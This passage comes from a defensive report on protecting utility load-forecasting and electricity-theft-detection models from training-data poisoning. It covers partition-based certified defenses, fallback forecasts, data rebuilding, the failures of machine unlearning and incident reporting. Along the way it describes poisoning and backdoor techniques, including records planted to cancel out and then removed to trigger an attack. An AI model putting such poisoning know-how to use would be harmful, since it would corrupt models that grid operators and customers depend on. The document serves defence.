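An analyst can also train several models on separate periods of the historical data and compare their forecasts. Suppose five models, each trained on one year from 2021 to 2025, predict tomorrow's peak as 10,020, 9,980, 10,050, 9,700 and 9,690 MW. The lower forecasts from the last two models suggest that something changed in 2024, although new batteries or a factory closure could also explain the drop. If the last two models were poisoned, the median, 9,980 MW, would still fall within the range of the other three forecasts, whatever the poisoned models predicted.

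For classifiers, this idea gives a mathematical guarantee. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) assigns each training record to exactly one partition, trains a separate classifier on each partition, and takes a majority vote. Adding or deleting one record can therefore change at most one vote.

Suppose 50 theft detectors vote on a customer, and 38 flag theft while 12 do not. If 12 votes changed, a majority of 26 to 24 would still flag theft, but a thirteenth change would produce a tie. The decision is therefore safe against any 12 added or deleted records. Overwriting a record counts as a deletion and an addition, so it could affect two detectors. If the utility assigns customers to partitions by a fixed account number, the guarantee covers 12 whole customers, including all their readings and labels. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data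 Poisoning Attacks* (2023), it also covers backdoors that the attacker can plant only by poisoning training data.

In practice, the guarantee can cover only a small number of added images. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of objects and animals, Levine and Feizi could guarantee at least half the test decisions against only nine added images. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they could guarantee the same share against more than 500.

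Using more partitions further limits each record's influence, but each model then has less training data and is usually less accurate. If a utility divided a three-year load history into 50 parts, each model's training data would include, on average, only one of the 50 hottest hours. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each part of the data in several models. But no form of voting helps if an attacker lowers the recorded load on every hot day, because every partition then contains false records.

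*A SISA-based Machine Unlearning Framework for Power Transformer Inter-Turn Short-Circuit Fault Localization* (2026) applies SISA to models that locate faults in power transformers. SISA also trains each model on its own partition of the data, but its purpose is to reduce the retraining needed to remove records. When the utility removes a record, it retrains only the model that learned from it. Xu and Teng note that this saves less retraining when the records to be removed are spread over many partitions.

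### Falling back to another forecast

Operators still need a forecast while the investigation continues. Under ISO New England's procedure, in the version valid until December 2025, forecasters blend several models and lower the weight of any that performs poorly or diverges from the rest. They can also keep the previous forecast by giving it a weight of 1 and every model a weight of 0, or adjust the result by hand.

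The blend includes a similar-day forecast. The software finds up to five past days with similar weather and the same type of weekday, and the forecaster adjusts their loads for growth and remaining weather differences. The *Load Forecasting Methodology* of the Philippine wholesale electricity market (WESM) also includes a similar-day method.

These measures suit ordinary model failures better than poisoning. If all the models were trained on the same false history, their forecasts may agree, and a sound model would be the one that diverges. A similar-day forecast takes its loads from the historical database, so it copies any false values there. ISO New England's forecasters must also update the forecast when the error exceeds 400 MW and they expect it to continue, but the average evening bias in the invented case is only 280 MW. A utility should therefore keep a fallback that uses separately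 stored loads, and rehearse switching to it.

An older model is a good fallback only if it was trained before the attack. Suppose an intruder first used a historian account on February 10, 2026, and changed load records from 2023. A model trained in January 2026 learned from the original values, but one trained in March is suspect, as is every value the account could have changed. If the attacker altered a meter instead, the false values began with the tampering, so the suspect period starts after the meter last passed a test.

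### Rebuilding the history and reviewing past decisions

Before repairing anything, the utility should copy the suspect database, logs and model files as evidence. It can then rebuild the data for the suspect period from the sources closest to the original measurements, such as device memories, settlement meters and backups made before the intrusion. It should rerun the validation and gap-filling steps on these data so that no estimate still depends on a false reading. The frozen copies of data from earlier training runs show which models used which values.

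The new model should then pass the full release test, since an incomplete clean-up can leave the attack in place. In experiments on classifiers, *Corrective Machine Unlearning* found that when manipulated records made up only 1% of the training data, deleting 80% of them and retraining still failed to remove the harm. Deleting some of the planted records can even set off an attack. *Hidden Poison* describes an attacker who plants two sets of records that cancel each other's effects and then asks for the removal of one set.

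The utility should also review any decisions it based on the poisoned forecasts, such as power purchases, reserve schedules or plans for new lines. If it used the forecasts to fill gaps in the load history, it needs to replace those estimates too. For a theft detector, the review should include customers whom the utility cleared or accused because of the model.

### Why deleting a record does not correct the model

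A trained model is a file of parameters, and deleting a record from the training data does not change that file. In the five-record example, the slope stays at 0.96 MW per degree until someone refits the line, even after the false load is deleted. Machine unlearning is meant to remove the record's effect from the parameters without full retraining.

Xu and Teng showed that, for a linear forecaster trained with squared error, one calculation can remove the influence of chosen records and give exactly the same parameters as retraining on the remaining data. For neural networks, they recalculated only the last layer and assumed that the earlier layers had learned from clean data, which a utility with poisoned historical data may not be able to assume. They also removed ordinary records, so their experiment did not test the removal of poisoned ones.

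In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, presented at a 2025 conference, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested whether unlearning removes the effects of poisoning. They gave eight unlearning methods a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computing time used for the original training. None consistently matched retraining on image or text classifiers. In one test, 1,250 poisoned images had lowered an image classifier's accuracy to 69.6%. Further training on clean data raised it to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% of a retrained model. But the same method usually failed against attacks aimed at particular images, which average accuracy does not reveal. They suggest that poison moves the model's parameters in directions that training on clean examples barely corrects.

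For a forecasting model, unlearning one reading means removing the effect of every training example that contains it. *On Unlearning for Time-series Forecasting* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compares unlearned models with models retrained without those examples. The table shows how far each model's forecasts were from the retrained model's on the removed examples. RDTU is the paper's own method, and TS-Unlearn is an earlier method for time series.

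| Data | Original model | TS-Unlearn | RDTU | Time for RDTU | Time for retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air quality | 6.6% | 7.6% | 4.6% | 12 s | 26 s |
| Traffic | 15.6% | 13.5% | 9.9% | 4 s | 13 s |
| Brain signals | 5.2% | 8.6% | 3.8% | 2 s | 9 s |
| Human movement | 12.0% | 12.8% | 9.8% | 6 s | 32 s |

RDTU brought the model closest to the retrained one, but 64% to 82% of the original difference between them remained. Some of that may be normal variation between training runs. On three of the four datasets, TS-Unlearn left the model further from the retrained one than the unchanged model was. The experiment removed ordinary data, and none of it came from a power grid.

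Ye's tests on financial models were also discouraging. Of 12 combinations of model and unlearning method, only one stayed close to the retrained model in every test period, and Ye attributes its success to a fixed setting that happened to suit the data. Retraining took 3 to 18 minutes, and models of similar size are common in load forecasting, so a utility would usually gain little from unlearning.

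Ye's definitions of deletion are more useful to a utility. A false load can affect a model as a value to predict, as an input, through averages and gap-filling estimates, or through the choice of model settings. Retraining should remove all four effects. Poor accuracy on the deleted period doesn't show that they are gone. In one of Ye's tests, a model that had never seen 2020 predicted that year almost as well as one trained on it, with scores of 0.51 and 0.55.

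### Reporting the incident

North American utilities may have to report an intrusion that poisoned their training data. Under the standard CIP-008-6, they report cybersecurity incidents to the Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC) and, in some cases, to the US Department of Homeland Security, according to ReliabilityFirst's *Event Analysis & Reporting*. The deadline is one hour after the utility determines that an incident is reportable, or the end of the next day for an attempted compromise. The recovery plan should therefore name who makes that determination.

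The standard covers high- and medium-impact control systems and the systems that protect access to them. Poisoned data on a business server would probably be reportable under it only if the intruder also compromised or tried to compromise a covered system. If a bad forecast contributed to a large loss of load, EOP-004, a separate standard for grid disturbances, could apply. ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that enforce the standards, accepts the US Energy Department's emergency form OE-417 in place of the EOP-004 form.

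These duties may change when the revised CIP standards that FERC approved in March 2026 take effect on April 1, 2028 (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions*, 2026). A utility with no duty to report can still warn E-ISAC, so that others who use the same weather station, data vendor or joint model can check their own histories.
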